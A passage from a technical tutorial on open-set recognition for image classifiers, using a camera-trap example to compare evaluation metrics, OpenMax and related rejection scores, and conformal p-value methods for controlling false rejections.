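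A designer who is unsure of β can calculate, for several plausible values, how many times worse a miss must be than a false rejection before the strict threshold is the better choice. If a miss is 50 times as bad, the strict threshold in the example is better whether 1% or 10% of the animals are unknown. If it is only 5 times as bad, the lenient threshold is better at 1% and the strict one at 10%, so the designer needs a more accurate estimate of how common unknown animals are.

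## Testing the rejector, and what comparisons have found

After choosing the settings, a designer can test the system on new photographs of the known species and on photographs of species not used in training or tuning. The results depend on how the designer measures errors and how closely the unknown species resemble the known ones.

### What the F-measure and AUROC hide

The F-measure describes a system at one threshold and combines two kinds of error, rejecting known classes and accepting unknown ones, into a single number. Suppose a strict and a lenient system each process 100 photographs of known animals and 100 of unknown ones, and correctly label every known animal they accept. The strict system rejects 20 known animals and accepts no unknown ones. The lenient system accepts all the known animals and 25 unknown ones. Both have an F-measure of 0.89, even though the lenient system assigns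 a wrong species to 25 animals and the strict system to none.

AUROC, the chance that a known input outscores an unknown one, needs no threshold and doesn't change with the share of unknown photographs in the test. But it doesn't measure whether known inputs get the right label, so a system that called every roe deer a fox could still have a perfect AUROC. It also averages over all thresholds, including many that nobody would use.

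Two systems can have similar AUROCs but different score distributions. System A scores 90% of unknown inputs below every known input and the other 10% above every known input. System B scores 75% of known inputs above every unknown input, and the other 25% have the same score distribution as the unknown inputs.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.90 | 0.875 |
| Miss rate when rejecting 5% of known inputs | 10% | 80% |
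| Known inputs accepted at a miss rate of 1% | 0% | 75% |

If the designer sets the threshold to reject 5% of known inputs, System B accepts 80% of unknown ones, despite its respectable AUROC. System B cannot tell some known inputs apart from unknown ones. To accept 95% of all known inputs, it has to accept 80% of that group, and so it accepts 80% of the unknown inputs too. System A does much better at this false rejection rate but is useless if the designer can tolerate a miss rate of only 1%.

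Real systems can behave like System B. Chen, Xiao and Fang (2026), in *Evidence-Guided Unknown Rejection for High-Confidence Near-Known Unknowns*, tested several scores on CUB, a collection of bird photographs, with 100 known and 100 unknown species. The top softmax probability had a higher AUROC than another score, ViM (0.852 against 0.826), but when each rejected 5% of the known birds, the softmax score missed 82% of the unknown ones and ViM missed 62%.

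### The OSCR curve

The open-set classification rate (OSCR) curve takes the labels into account. For every threshold θ, it sets the miss rate against the correct classification rate:

correct classification rate = known inputs with the right label and a score of at least θ / all known inputs

Suppose the camera trap's system accepts 950 of 1,000 known photographs and labels 900 of them correctly. It also accepts 20 of 100 unknown photographs. Its correct classification rate is then 90% at a miss rate of 20%. If the threshold is so low that the system accepts everything, the miss rate is 100% and the correct classification rate is the ordinary closed-set accuracy.

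*Large-Scale Evaluation of Open-Set Image Classification Techniques* (Bisgin, Palechor and colleagues, 2024) recommends this curve and strongly discourages using AUROC. The curve follows one already common in face recognition, and Bisgin and colleagues read it at miss rates of 0.1%, 1% and 10%. Some systems give so many unknown inputs a score of practically 1 that no threshold reaches the lower rates. The curves then cover different ranges, so Bisgin and colleagues also object to comparing the areas under them. *GHOST* reports these areas but warns that they combine all possible thresholds, which is not how a deployed system operates.

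The OSCR curve has limits too. A designer with only known data cannot find the threshold that gives a 1% miss rate, so an auditor should also report both rates at the threshold the deployed system will use. Measuring the lowest miss rates requires many unknown test images, because with 1,000 of them a rate of 0.1% means the system accepted only one. And since the curve averages over the known classes, it can hide a class that the system nearly always rejects.

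### Better-trained networks and the maximum logit

Many papers that proposed new open-set methods compared them with a softmax threshold on a poorly trained network. *Open-Set Recognition* (Vaze, Han and colleagues, 2021) examined how much of the reported progress came from better training. The study trained a small network with three methods on standard image data sets, treating some classes as known and the rest as unknown. Across data sets and methods, the correlation between closed-set accuracy and AUROC was 0.95.

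Part of this correlation could arise because some collections are easier than others in both respects. This does not affect the ImageNet results, since every network had the same known classes. Across different types of network, the correlation was 0.88 for unknown classes similar to the known ones and 0.63 for less similar ones. Within a single family of networks, it was at least 0.99.

Vaze and colleagues then improved the baseline with longer training, more varied training images and softened labels. They also replaced the top softmax probability with the maximum logit, the highest number in the activation vector. Softmax discards much of the information in the overall size of these numbers. Unknown images tend to produce shorter feature vectors, and the maximum logit can reflect that difference.

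Better training raised the softmax baseline's average AUROC over six benchmarks from 79.0% to 92.8%. Switching to the maximum logit raised it to 94.6%. ARPL+CS, an elaborate method that generates confusing examples during training, reached 94.5% with similar training improvements.

The main comparison did not include OpenMax, so it does not test EVT calibration directly, but it shows why scores need to be compared on the same network. For example, Lyu and colleagues report that their Weibull-based MetaMax has an AUROC 0.2 to 1.6 percentage points higher than the maximum logit on four of these benchmarks. They used a different, larger type of network, so the difference may not be due to the calibration.

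### OpenMax in the OpenOOD benchmarks

*OpenOOD* (2022) is a collection of benchmarks that tests many rejection methods under common conditions and separates near unknowns, which resemble the known classes in meaning, from far ones. *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (2026) still included OpenMax in its comparison. The table shows the AUROCs, in per cent, that *Out-of-Distribution Detection Should Use Conformal Prediction (and Vice-versa?)* (2024) reports for OpenMax and the top softmax probability. ImageNet-200 is a version of ImageNet with 200 known classes.

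| Known classes | Near unknowns, OpenMax | Near unknowns, softmax | Far unknowns, OpenMax | Far unknowns, softmax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 87.2 | 87.7 | 89.5 | 91.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | 76.7 | 80.4 | 79.1 | 77.6 |
| ImageNet-200 | 80.4 | 83.3 | 90.4 | 90.2 |

OpenMax did worse than softmax on near unknowns in all three cases and slightly better on far unknowns in two. AUROC alone gives little reason to use OpenMax, but it is a poor indicator of performance at very low miss rates.

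### EVT and simpler scores on the same ImageNet features

Bisgin and colleagues compared OpenMax and the Extreme Value Machine (EVM) with softmax and maximum-logit thresholds on features from the same networks. They designed three tests from ImageNet classes. In the far test, the known classes were dog breeds and the unknown classes included vehicles, devices and food. In the intermediate test, the known classes were again dogs and the unknown classes were other four-legged animals. In the near test, the known and unknown classes came from the same broad categories.

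The table gives the correct classification rate for networks trained only on the known classes. Their accuracy without rejection was about 68% in the far and intermediate tests and 78% in the near test.

| Score | Far, 1% miss rate | Far, 10% miss rate | Intermediate, 10% miss rate | Near, 10% miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top softmax probability | 31.9% | 55.0% | 44.0% | 54.0% |
| Maximum logit | 50.3% | 65.6% | 50.1% | 51.9% |
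| OpenMax | 55.4% | 61.6% | 41.6% | 54.6% |
| EVM | 30.7% | 58.9% | 45.2% | 52.4% |

OpenMax was best on far unknowns at the strict miss rate, but the maximum logit beat it at a 10% miss rate and was clearly better in the intermediate test. In the near test, OpenMax beat softmax by only 0.6 points, which could easily be chance.

The far test also shows that choosing a score by AUROC can mean picking the worse one for an application that can tolerate very few misses. Bisgin and colleagues trained another network to give every known class the same probability on images from an additional set of negative classes. On this network, the maximum logit had an AUROC of 0.979 and OpenMax 0.954. But at a miss rate of 0.1%, OpenMax correctly classified 36% of the known images and the maximum logit 21%.

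Bisgin and colleagues tuned the EVT methods on the negative classes, which gave them an advantage over softmax and the maximum logit, which had no settings to tune. Even so, on the network trained with negatives, the EVM correctly classified only 3% of known images at a 1% miss rate in the far test, compared with 41% for softmax. Bisgin and colleagues suggest that the EVM does poorly because it uses distances between known classes to predict where unknown inputs will lie, whereas OpenMax uses only distances within each class. They also suggest that settings tuned on the negative classes carry over badly to other unknowns.

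The tuned settings also raise doubts about the role of extreme value theory. For networks trained only on the known classes, the best tail sizes for OpenMax were 750 and 1,000. ImageNet classes have at most about 1,300 training images, so these tails included most of the class. The limit theorems do not justify tails this large, as with the EVM on ImageNet. Bisgin and colleagues also had to multiply the training distances by 2 or 2.3 to get a good fit to new data, probably because the network had trained on the same images.

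### Per-class normalisation without extreme values

OpenMax compares an input's distance from its class mean with the spread of that class, and this comparison can be made without a Weibull distribution. *GHOST*, co-written by Terrance Boult, who helped develop both OpenMax and the EVM, keeps the per-class comparison but drops extreme value theory. One reason is that a few mislabelled images can dominate a curve fitted to the largest distances, but they affect a mean and standard deviation much less.

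For each feature d, GHOST stores the mean μ_d and standard deviation σ_d of the class. It then divides the top logit z of a new input by the input's total deviation from the predicted class:

γ = z / Σ |φ_d − μ_d|/σ_d

Here φ_d is the input's value for feature d, and the system rejects the input if γ is below a threshold. In tests with MAE-H, a large vision network, the known classes were the standard 1,000 ImageNet classes. The unknown images came from OpenImage-O, a set drawn from a public image database, and from other ImageNet classes that are close in meaning to the known ones.

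| Score | AUROC, OpenImage-O | Miss rate at 5% false rejections, OpenImage-O | AUROC, similar classes | Miss rate at 5% false rejections, similar classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GHOST | 0.95 | 26% | 0.81 | 62% |
| Top softmax probability | 0.87 | 52% | 0.75 | 75% |
| Maximum logit | 0.82 | 49% | 0.71 | 74% |

GHOST also treated the known classes more evenly. At a 10% miss rate on OpenImage-O, the standard deviation of the correct classification rate across classes was 17% of the mean for GHOST and 38% for softmax. The maximum logit had a lower AUROC than softmax on this network, so its advantage in the experiments by Vaze and colleagues does not carry over to every model.

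These results support per-class normalisation, but they don't show that the normal distribution is the right model. The researchers tested 1.28 million feature distributions for normality and rejected it for 2.8% of them (about 36,000), which they take as consistent with their hypothesis. But they also corrected for the number of tests, so there should be almost no rejections if every distribution is normal. The rejections are therefore evidence against normality, although the method may still work well when the distributions are only roughly normal.

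The formula also doesn't guarantee that the accepted region is bounded. The researchers argue that dividing by the deviation makes the score fall with distance, as open-set theory requires. But the top logit is a linear function of the features, and in some directions it can grow as fast as the deviation. Far along such a direction, γ approaches a constant. If that constant exceeds the threshold, the system accepts inputs at any distance.

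A more direct test of the Weibull distribution would keep OpenMax's class means and distances but replace each fitted curve with a percentile of the training distances. The comparison by Bisgin and colleagues does not include this variant, and the main tables for GHOST include neither OpenMax nor the EVM. These results therefore do not show how much of OpenMax's advantage on far unknowns comes from extreme value theory and how much comes from measuring distances separately for each class.

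### Faces, faults and radio signals

EVT has a stronger record in some narrower applications. In the face comparisons from 2010, a Weibull fit had half the equal error rate of a simple threshold on the top score. Face recognition suits EVT because photographs of other people provide the data for the fit, even if the gallery has only one photograph of each person. Many face recognition systems also need very low miss rates, the conditions under which OpenMax compared most favorably in the ImageNet tests.

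The Weibull-based method of Li, Atoui and Li also did well in fault diagnosis. But OpenMax, which also uses a Weibull fit, did much worse on the same simulated chemical plant, so the better result may owe more to the learned features and the use of several cluster centres per class than to the Weibull fit. The results of Gao and colleagues' drone recogniser are similarly hard to attribute, because it also trains on generated examples of the unknown.

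Near unknowns are also a problem in these applications. In *Known Meets Unknown*, Zhao, Fang and colleagues (2025) studied three public data sets, SCADA, GAS and ELECTRA, with half of the classes unknown. Their measure of uncertainty separated known from unknown inputs well when the classes did not overlap in feature space, but much less well when they did. They therefore added two classifiers, and they report better results than OpenMax and PostMax on most measures. However, they chose their settings using validation data that included examples of the unknown classes, which a designer would not normally have.

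### Near and far unknowns

Benchmarks usually define unknown classes as near or far by the meaning of the classes or the source of the images. *Towards Open World Detection* (2025), a survey, counts data sets with very different content or style as far, so handwritten digits are far unknowns when the known classes are ordinary objects. Open space, by contrast, depends on distances in feature space, so an unknown class that is far in meaning need not lie in open space.

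Results depend heavily on whether the unknowns are near or far. *Hybrid Energy Based Model in the Feature Space for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2023) reports that on ImageNet, OpenMax averaged an AUROC of 84.9% for far unknowns and 66.0% for near ones. Much of the gap comes from ImageNet-O, one of the four near sets. Its creators chose images that a network misclassified as known classes with high confidence, and OpenMax scored 32.1% on it, worse than random guessing. Without ImageNet-O, the near average is 77.3%.

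Vaze and colleagues built a benchmark that varies similarity more systematically. For birds, they used 312 labelled attributes, such as bill shape and breast colour, to sort the unknown species by their resemblance to the known ones. The maximum logit had an AUROC of 88.3% for the less similar species and 79.3% for the more similar ones. On ImageNet, choosing more similar unknown classes lowered AUROC by 5 to 6 points, whereas increasing the number of unknown classes from 1,000 to 10,000 lowered it by only about 0.6. Similarity therefore mattered much more in these tests than the number of classes, which is all the openness index measures.

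### The familiarity hypothesis

To explain this pattern, Thomas Dietterich and Alexander Guyer suggested in *The Familiarity Hypothesis* (2022) that deep networks reject unknown images because the images lack familiar features, not because the networks detect anything new in them. *Familiarity-Based Open-Set Recognition Under Adversarial Attacks* (2023) accordingly treats the top softmax probability as one of several familiarity scores.

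Suppose the camera trap's network has learned to respond to brown fur, hooves and large ears. A capercaillie has none of these, so its features are weak and the system can reject it. A muntjac has all three, and its small tusks cannot lower the score if the network never learned a feature for tusks. The hypothesis also predicts false rejections, for example when a tree hides most of a roe deer and few familiar features remain visible.

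Standard benchmarks can miss this second problem because their known test images closely resemble the training images. *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023) therefore includes tests with images of known classes that differ from the training images, for example in style. The system should accept these images and still reject new classes. An equivalent test for a camera trap would include roe deer photographed in fog or at a new site.

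The hypothesis also implies that unfamiliar photographs, because they mostly produce weak features, would have unusually short feature vectors that lie closer to the origin than those of known classes. This fits the shorter feature vectors that Vaze and colleagues mention. By contrast, the geometric examples that motivate open space risk place an unknown input a thousand units beyond the known data, where a linear classifier is most confident. A limit on the distance from a class mean can still reject inputs near the origin, but so can a threshold on the maximum logit, even though its accepted region is unbounded. This may explain why guaranteeing a bounded region adds so little on ordinary benchmarks.

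### Confident mistakes with large pre-trained encoders

Chen and colleagues trained a linear classifier on features from DINOv2, a large network pre-trained without labels, and measured the miss rate among unknown images that received a softmax confidence of at least 0.9. The unknown classes were birds from CUB, aircraft variants from FGVC-Aircraft, and ImageNet classes similar to 500 known ones.

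At its default threshold, the softmax score accepted 44% of these high-confidence images on CUB, 87% on Aircraft and 76% on ImageNet. It accepted 16%, 31% and 22% of all unknown images. These figures imply that 37% of all the unknown birds, 36% of the aircraft and 28% of the ImageNet images had a confidence of at least 0.9. Accepting high-confidence unknowns is especially harmful when people review only the low-confidence decisions. But the measure puts softmax at a disadvantage, because it counts only the images to which softmax gives the highest confidence.

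Better features did not solve the problem. On Aircraft, replacing features from ResNet-50, an older network, with DINOv2 features raised the high-confidence miss rate of the softmax score from 48% to 87%. This comparison may overstate how much a stronger encoder worsens the problem, because the system accepted and correctly labelled only 10% of known aircraft with ResNet-50, compared with 50% with DINOv2. With ResNet-50, it may have missed fewer unknowns because it accepted fewer images of any kind. A fair test would compare the encoders at the same false rejection rate.

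An encoder's training data can also distort such comparisons. Vaze and colleagues found that a vision transformer did better on unknown classes than its closed-set accuracy would suggest, but it had seen those classes during pre-training.

Chen and colleagues' method, EGUR-A, accepts an image only if there is enough evidence for the predicted class. It checks whether the image lies close to training examples of that class, whether another class is about as close, and whether most neighbouring examples have the predicted label. It combines these checks with a measure of how poorly the known data as a whole explain the image's features. The table compares EGUR-A with softmax at the same false rejection rates.

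| | CUB | Aircraft | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| False rejection rate | 41% | 70% | 24% |
| High-confidence miss rate, softmax | 26% | 33% | 85% |
| High-confidence miss rate, EGUR-A | 20% | 7% | 34% |
| Overall miss rate, softmax | 10% | 12% | 24% |
| Overall miss rate, EGUR-A | 12% | 9% | 13% |

EGUR-A makes fewer confident mistakes, but it rejects 41% of known birds and 70% of known aircraft, which few operators could accept. On CUB, it also has a higher overall miss rate than softmax. The main comparison included no EVT score, so it does not show how OpenMax would have done.

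One experiment provides direct evidence on whether real unknowns lie in open space. On Aircraft, Chen and colleagues tried rejecting inputs using only their distance to the nearest training examples of the predicted class, with a separate limit for each class. These limits rejected 17% of known aircraft but accepted 54% of the high-confidence unknown ones. More than half of those unknown aircraft were therefore within the same distance limits as most known aircraft. Fitting a better tail to the same distances could tighten the limits but would also reject more known aircraft. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their own method also cannot separate unknown inputs that fully overlap with a known class in feature space.

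## Guaranteeing the false rejection rate with conformal p-values

The system needs a threshold on its score, whether that score is a plain distance or an OpenMax probability. Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and his collaborators developed, sets the threshold by ranking each new input among known examples held out from training. On average, the system then rejects known inputs at no more than a rate the designer chose in advance. This guarantee holds for any score and any number of held-out examples, and it doesn't require fitting a distribution.

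### From a score to a p-value

Let a(x) be a novelty score that is high when the input x looks unlike the known classes. The maximum logit is high for familiar inputs, so a designer who uses it as the score must first reverse its sign. Bates, Candès and colleagues use a four-step procedure in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (2021).

1. Train the network and fix every setting of the score, such as the tail size, on one part of the known data.
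2. Compute the score of n other known examples, the calibration set.
3. For a new input x, count the calibration examples that score at least as high as x, add one, and divide by n + 1. The result is the conformal p-value p(x).
4. Reject x if p(x) is at most the chosen level α.

Suppose the score is the distance from a photograph to the average roe deer, and the calibration set contains 1,000 photographs of roe deer. If 4 of them are at least as far from the average as a new photograph, the new photograph's p-value is 5/1001, or about 0.005. The system rejects the new photograph at a level of 5% or 1% but accepts it at 0.1%.

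Conformal p-values depend only on the order of the scores, so with a single class an extreme value fit leaves them unchanged, except for ties where the curve is flat. When one calibration set contains several classes, the fit can change the p-values because it changes how examples of one class rank against those of another.

The calibration examples must not have been used to train the network. Training photographs usually lie closer to the class average than new ones do, so a designer who ranked new photographs among them would reject too many roe deer.

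### Why the ranks control false rejections

Suppose the new input belongs to a known class and is exchangeable with the n calibration examples. Since step 1 has already fixed the score function, each of the n + 1 inputs is equally likely to be the new one, whatever their scores are.

Let k be the largest whole number that does not exceed α(n + 1). The system rejects the new input exactly when at most k of the n + 1 scores, including its own, are at least as high as its own. At most k of the inputs can meet this condition, because if k + 1 did, the lowest-scoring of them would have at least k + 1 scores at least as high as its own and so would fail it. The probability that the new input is one of them is at most k/(n + 1), which is at most α.

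For n = 1,000 and α = 0.05, k is 50 and the bound is 50/1001, just under 5%. The bound holds even with ties, and without them the probability is exactly k/(n + 1).

The proof does not depend on the quality of the score. If the score were a random number, the system would still reject about 5% of roe deer, but it would also reject only about 5% of muntjac, a miss rate of 95%. With a score that ranks muntjac as more typical than most roe deer, it could miss every muntjac. The conformal guarantee covers only known inputs, so bounding the miss rate requires further assumptions.

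The guarantee on the false rejection rate doesn't bound the accepted region either. A linear SVM with a conformal threshold still accepts a half-space. But if the score is the distance to the nearest training example and α is at least 1/(n + 1), the threshold is one of the calibration distances, so the accepted region is bounded and the false rejection guarantee still holds.

### One calibration set and the average over many

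The 5% false rejection rate is an average over all the calibration sets the designer might have drawn. A deployed system uses only one, so its actual rate may be higher or lower.

The system rejects every input that scores above the k-th highest calibration score. For continuous scores, the share of known inputs it rejects has exactly the same distribution as the k-th smallest of n independent random numbers drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, which is a Beta distribution with parameters k and n + 1 − k. Bates and colleagues restate this result from earlier work. With 1,000 calibration examples and a level of 5%, the parameters are 50 and 951, the mean is about 0.05 and the standard deviation is about 0.007. The table gives the figures for three calibration set sizes.

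| Calibration examples | Mean false rejection rate | Standard deviation | Chance that the rate exceeds 6% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.95% | 2.1 points | 28% |
| 1,000 | 5.0% | 0.7 points | 8% |
| 10,000 | 5.0% | 0.2 points | 0.001% |

Almost half of all calibration sets of 1,000 examples give a false rejection rate above 5%, though usually not far above it. Lower levels need more data, because the relative spread is roughly 1/√(nα). Bates and colleagues point out that at a level of 1%, the rate could quite possibly exceed 1.5% even with 1,600 calibration examples.

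A designer who wants a guarantee for the particular system being deployed can use a stricter cut-off. With 1,000 calibration examples, rejecting an input only when its p-value is at most 41/1001 keeps the false rejection rate at or below 5% for at least 90% of calibration sets. This lowers the average rate to 4.1%, but the system will probably miss a few more unknown inputs.

This works for one level fixed in advance. Choosing a level after seeing the scores requires a bound that holds for every level at once, which Bates and colleagues call calibration-conditional validity. They find numbers b₁ ≤ b₂ ≤ … ≤ bₙ such that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the smallest of n random numbers drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1 is below b₁, the second smallest is below b₂, and so on. They replace each p-value i/(n + 1) with bᵢ. With 1,000 calibration examples and δ = 0.1, one version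 of this adjustment raises a p-value of 0.025 to about 0.038, and the smallest possible p-value from 0.001 to 0.0046. The adjusted values are valid at all levels for 90% of calibration sets.

### Testing a whole batch of photographs

If unknown animals are rare enough, most of the photographs a system rejects will show known animals, even when its false rejection rate is low. The designer can limit this share by applying the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to conformal p-values. For a batch of m photographs and a target share q, the procedure finds the largest r for which at least r photographs have p-values of at most rq/m, and rejects those photographs. Bates and colleagues prove that the share of rejected photographs that show known animals is then at most q, on average over calibration sets and batches.

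Suppose a camera takes 10,000 photographs, 100 of them of unknown species, and the designer sets q to 20%. With 1,000 calibration examples, the smallest possible p-value is 1/1001, and the procedure can reject photographs with this p-value only if there are at least 50 of them. About 10 photographs of known species will have it by chance. If 60 photographs of unknown species also score higher than every calibration example, the procedure rejects all 70, of which about 14% show known species. If only 30 do, there are 40 such photographs, and the procedure may reject nothing. It can miss any number of unknowns because it only controls the share of rejected photographs that show known species.

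Some methods for combining p-values are not valid here, because all the p-values depend on the same calibration set. Fisher's combination test, which checks whether a batch contains any outliers, assumes independent p-values. Bates and colleagues show that when the batch is three times as large as the calibration set and both are large, Fisher's test at a nominal 5% level gives a false alarm 20.5% of the time.

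### Small classes and fitted tails

A single calibration set for all species controls only their combined false rejection rate. If 4% of the known animals are badgers, the system could reject every badger and still stay within a 5% limit. To limit the rate for each species, the designer can rank a new photograph separately among each species' held-out examples, which gives one p-value per species, and reject it only if every p-value is at most α.

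A rare species may then have too few held-out examples. With 50 held-out badgers, the smallest possible p-value is 1/51, or about 2%. At a level of 1%, no photograph can be ruled out as a badger, however far it is from the nearest example. The guarantee still holds, because a system that rejects nothing makes no false rejections, but the system is useless. A 1% level requires at least 99 examples, and a limit of one false rejection in 10,000 requires at least 9,999.

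At these levels, a fitted tail has an advantage because a generalised Pareto distribution (GPD) still gives a finite cut-off, although the designer has to trust the model beyond the observed data.

*Extreme Conformal Prediction* (Pasche, Lam and Engelke, 2025) combines the two methods. It uses ordinary conformal ranks when the calibration set is large enough and fits a GPD to the calibration scores when it is not. Because the fitted cut-off may be too low, the method instead uses the upper end of a confidence interval for the cut-off.

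Let U be the upper end of an interval that contains the true cut-off for level α₁ with probability at least 1 − α₂. If the interval contains the cut-off, the score of a new input from a known class is at most U with probability at least 1 − α₁. The overall probability is therefore at least (1 − α₁)(1 − α₂), so setting both levels to about α/2 gives the desired 1 − α. Pasche and colleagues developed this argument for predicting numerical quantities such as river flow, but it applies to scores in general, so a designer could use U as a rejection threshold.

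In their simulations, the GPD cut-off without the safety margin was often too low when the calibration set was small and the level extreme. The most cautious type of interval, based on the profile likelihood, reached the target in nearly every setting, but computing it failed in up to 85% of runs with 1,000 calibration examples and a level of 1 in 100,000. In a test on the river Aare in Bern, they calibrated on ten years of data and predicted the next 38. At a level of 1 in 10,000, the ordinary conformal intervals were infinite, while the extended ones were finite and met the target.

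The safety margin could make a rejection threshold very loose. In the roe deer example, with 20 distances above 5 and a fitted scale of 0.5, the cut-off for 1 in 20,000 is about 8 if the tail is exponential. But 20 distances leave the shape parameter so uncertain that a 99.995% confidence interval would include values up to about 0.9. With a shape of 0.9 and the same scale, the cut-off would be more than 120. This calculation is rough because a real fit would adjust the scale too, but a threshold near 120 would reject very few muntjac.

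The combination also loses the conformal guarantee. The proof requires the confidence interval to have its stated coverage, but an interval based on a GPD has that coverage only approximately, in large samples and far out in the tail. Pasche and colleagues acknowledge that they lose the finite-sample guarantee, and add that no method can bound a quantile beyond the data without further assumptions about the distribution.

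### Empty sets as a sign of novelty

With a separate p-value for each class, the system can return the set of classes whose p-value exceeds α. A single label is an ordinary answer, several labels mean the input is ambiguous, and an empty set means it is unusual for every known class. A roe deer gets an empty set only if its p-value for the roe deer class is at most α, so the false rejection rate for each class is at most α.

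*Cautious Deep Learning* (Hechtlinger, Póczos and Wasserman, 2018) uses empty sets in this way. It scores each class y by an estimate of p(x|y), the density of inputs x within that class. Many earlier conformal classifiers used p(y|x), the probability of the class given the input, which a softmax estimates. With p(y|x), an input is most likely to get an empty set when all classes are equally probable, although the set should then contain every class. An input far from all the data can still receive a single label, as it can with a softmax threshold.

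For ImageNet, Hechtlinger and colleagues estimated a density for each of the 1,000 classes from the features of a trained network. At a level of 1%, the system returned an empty set for all 100 images of random noise. At a level of 50%, it also returned an empty set for 11 paintings by Jackson Pollock, seven of which an ordinary network assigned to classes such as "spider web" with more than 50% probability. But about a quarter of ordinary ImageNet photographs also received an empty set at that level. The result on noise is more convincing, although noise is easy to recognize as unknown.

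The paper makes a small error in setting the threshold: it takes a quantile of the held-out scores without adding one to the count. With 100 held-out examples and a level of 5%, the prediction set includes the true class with probability 95/101, or 94.1%, rather than the claimed 95%. Using conformal p-values corrects this.

An empty prediction set does not prove that an input is novel, because inputs from known classes can also produce one. When Hechtlinger and colleagues tested their method on celebrity faces with two classes, the share of empty sets was roughly α, even though every face belonged to a known class. If the classes are easy to separate, the sets rarely contain a second label, and nearly all of the permitted errors are empty sets. *Conformal Bayesian Computation* (2021) reports that almost 19% of the sets were empty on a breast cancer dataset with two classes.

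### The same false rejection rate with different miss rates

The density of a single class can be a poor score for telling classes apart. *Prediction and outlier detection in classification problems* (Guan and Tibshirani, 2019) proposes BCOPS, which also uses unlabelled inputs from where the system will be used. For each known class, it trains a classifier to separate examples of that class from the unlabelled inputs and uses its output as the score. If the unlabelled photographs include many muntjac, the classifier can learn what distinguishes them from roe deer without anyone labelling them.

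BCOPS divides the labelled and unlabelled data into two halves and scores the inputs in each half with a classifier trained on the other. A new roe deer is therefore still exchangeable with the roe deer it is ranked against, so the guarantee holds for each class.

Guan and Tibshirani compared BCOPS with two other scores on artificial data with ten features. The two known classes differed mainly in the first feature. The unknown class made up a third of the test data and differed from both known classes in the second feature. They set the level to 5% for all three scores.

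| Score | Known inputs whose set contained the true class | Known inputs with only the correct label | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Density of the class | 96–97% | 57% | 54% |
| Density of the class relative to all known data | 94–95% | 94% | 80% |
| BCOPS | 96–97% | 95% | 16% |

All three scores had false rejection rates close to the 5% level for the known classes, but their miss rates ranged from 16% to 80%, so coverage alone would not have shown which score was best.

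BCOPS needs enough unknown inputs in the unlabelled data to learn from. Unknown inputs made up a third of the test data here. In a test on handwritten digits, four of the ten digits were unknown, and BCOPS also did best on the unknown classes. Network intrusion data was a harder test because new kinds of attack made up only about 3.5% of some 180,000 connections. Guan and Tibshirani estimate that BCOPS rejected 95% of these attacks at a level of 0.05%. Their estimate relies on the assumption that unknown inputs never fall where a known class is most concentrated. A muntjac with the features of a typical roe deer would violate that assumption.

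### Good–Turing p-values for new labels

*Conformal Inference for Open-Set and Imbalanced Classification* (Xie, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) instead treats all labelled examples and the new input as exchangeable draws from one population with many possible labels, some of which have not yet appeared. A new label therefore comes from the same distribution as the known labels, rather than being an outlier from another.

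Ordinary conformal sets fail in this setting because they can contain only labels from the training data. In one of Xie and colleagues' examples, the next label after 100 observations is new with probability one half, so sets designed to contain the true label 90% of the time contain it at most 50% of the time.

Their remedy is to test whether the next label is new. Suppose a camera records 1,000 animals, an expert identifies all of them, and 30 species appear exactly once. The p-value for the hypothesis that the next animal belongs to a new species is

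(number of species seen once + 1) / (n + 1) = 31/1001

or about 0.031. This is close to the classical Good–Turing estimate of the probability of a new species, which is the share of observations that belong to species seen once, here 30/1000.

The proof again uses only ranks. The next label is new exactly when it appears only once among all n + 1 labels. If s of these labels appear only once, then by exchangeability the last label is one of them with probability s/(n + 1). If it is one of them, its p-value is also s/(n + 1). The probability that the label is new and has a p-value of at most α is therefore at most α.

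A small p-value here is evidence against novelty, whereas in the earlier tests it was evidence for it. At a level of 5%, the system would rule out a new species whatever the photograph showed. At 1% it could not rule one out, so every prediction set would have to include a "joker", a symbol that stands for all unseen labels. A p-value that uses features can differ between photographs, because it counts only those species seen once whose photographs look at least as much like the common species as the new photograph does. If there are 3 of these, the p-value falls to 4/1001, or 0.004, and the system can leave out the joker even at the 1% level.

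Xie and colleagues combine this test with an ordinary conformal set and a test of whether the label has been seen before. If the three error levels add up to α, the final set contains the true label, or the joker when the label is new, with probability at least 1 − α. They recommend using the data to choose how to divide α among the three. They acknowledge that this may invalidate the theorem, but report that coverage held in their experiments.

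This guarantee doesn't bound the miss rate on its own either, because it limits how often an input is new but the system rules that out. If 1% of animals belong to new species, a system can miss all of them and stay within a limit of 5%. A designer who knew how common new species are could derive a bound. For example, if 10% of animals belong to new species and the limit is 1%, the miss rate is at most 10%.

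But that bound would depend on the assumption about how new labels arise, which many training sets violate. If a designer collects 1,000 photographs each of roe deer and foxes, no species appears only once, so the p-value is 1/2001. The system then rules out a new species at every usual significance level, because the designer's choice of classes left out all the rare ones. The assumption also fails if muntjac reach the area after the expert has finished labelling. Xie and colleagues' method suits a record of everything a camera has photographed in a place where the mix of species is stable.

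### When the known classes change

Exchangeability can also fail for the known classes. If the camera moves to a new site with different light and vegetation, the roe deer there may have higher novelty scores than those in the calibration set. Suppose the scores follow a normal distribution and the cut-off rejects 5% at the old site. If the average score rises by half a standard deviation, the false rejection rate becomes 13%, and if it rises by one standard deviation, the rate becomes 26%. The p-values alone can't distinguish this shift from an increase in unknown animals passing the camera, since either would lead to more rejections.

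A change in the proportions of the known species does less harm. It can break a guarantee based on one pooled calibration set, because the new mix may contain more of a species that the system often rejects. Guan and Tibshirani point out that separate p-values for each class remain valid as long as the distribution of photographs within each species stays the same.

For gradual or seasonal change, the designer can give more weight to the calibration examples that most resemble current conditions. Pasche and colleagues did this for the Aare by giving more weight to past days that were closer in the calendar to the day being predicted. The same could be done for roe deer, whose coats change between summer and winter. The correction is only as accurate as the weights, and it cannot account for conditions missing from the calibration set.

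The simplest fix at a new site is to collect a new calibration set, which doesn't require retraining the network. With 200 local photographs of known animals and a level of 5%, the average false rejection rate is again just under 5%, with a standard deviation of about 1.5 percentage points. The designer has to label a random sample of all the camera's photographs and keep every known animal in it. Using only photographs that the old system accepted would leave out the most unusual roe deer, and the new cut-off would reject too many known animals.

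## What PAC theory can promise about missed unknowns

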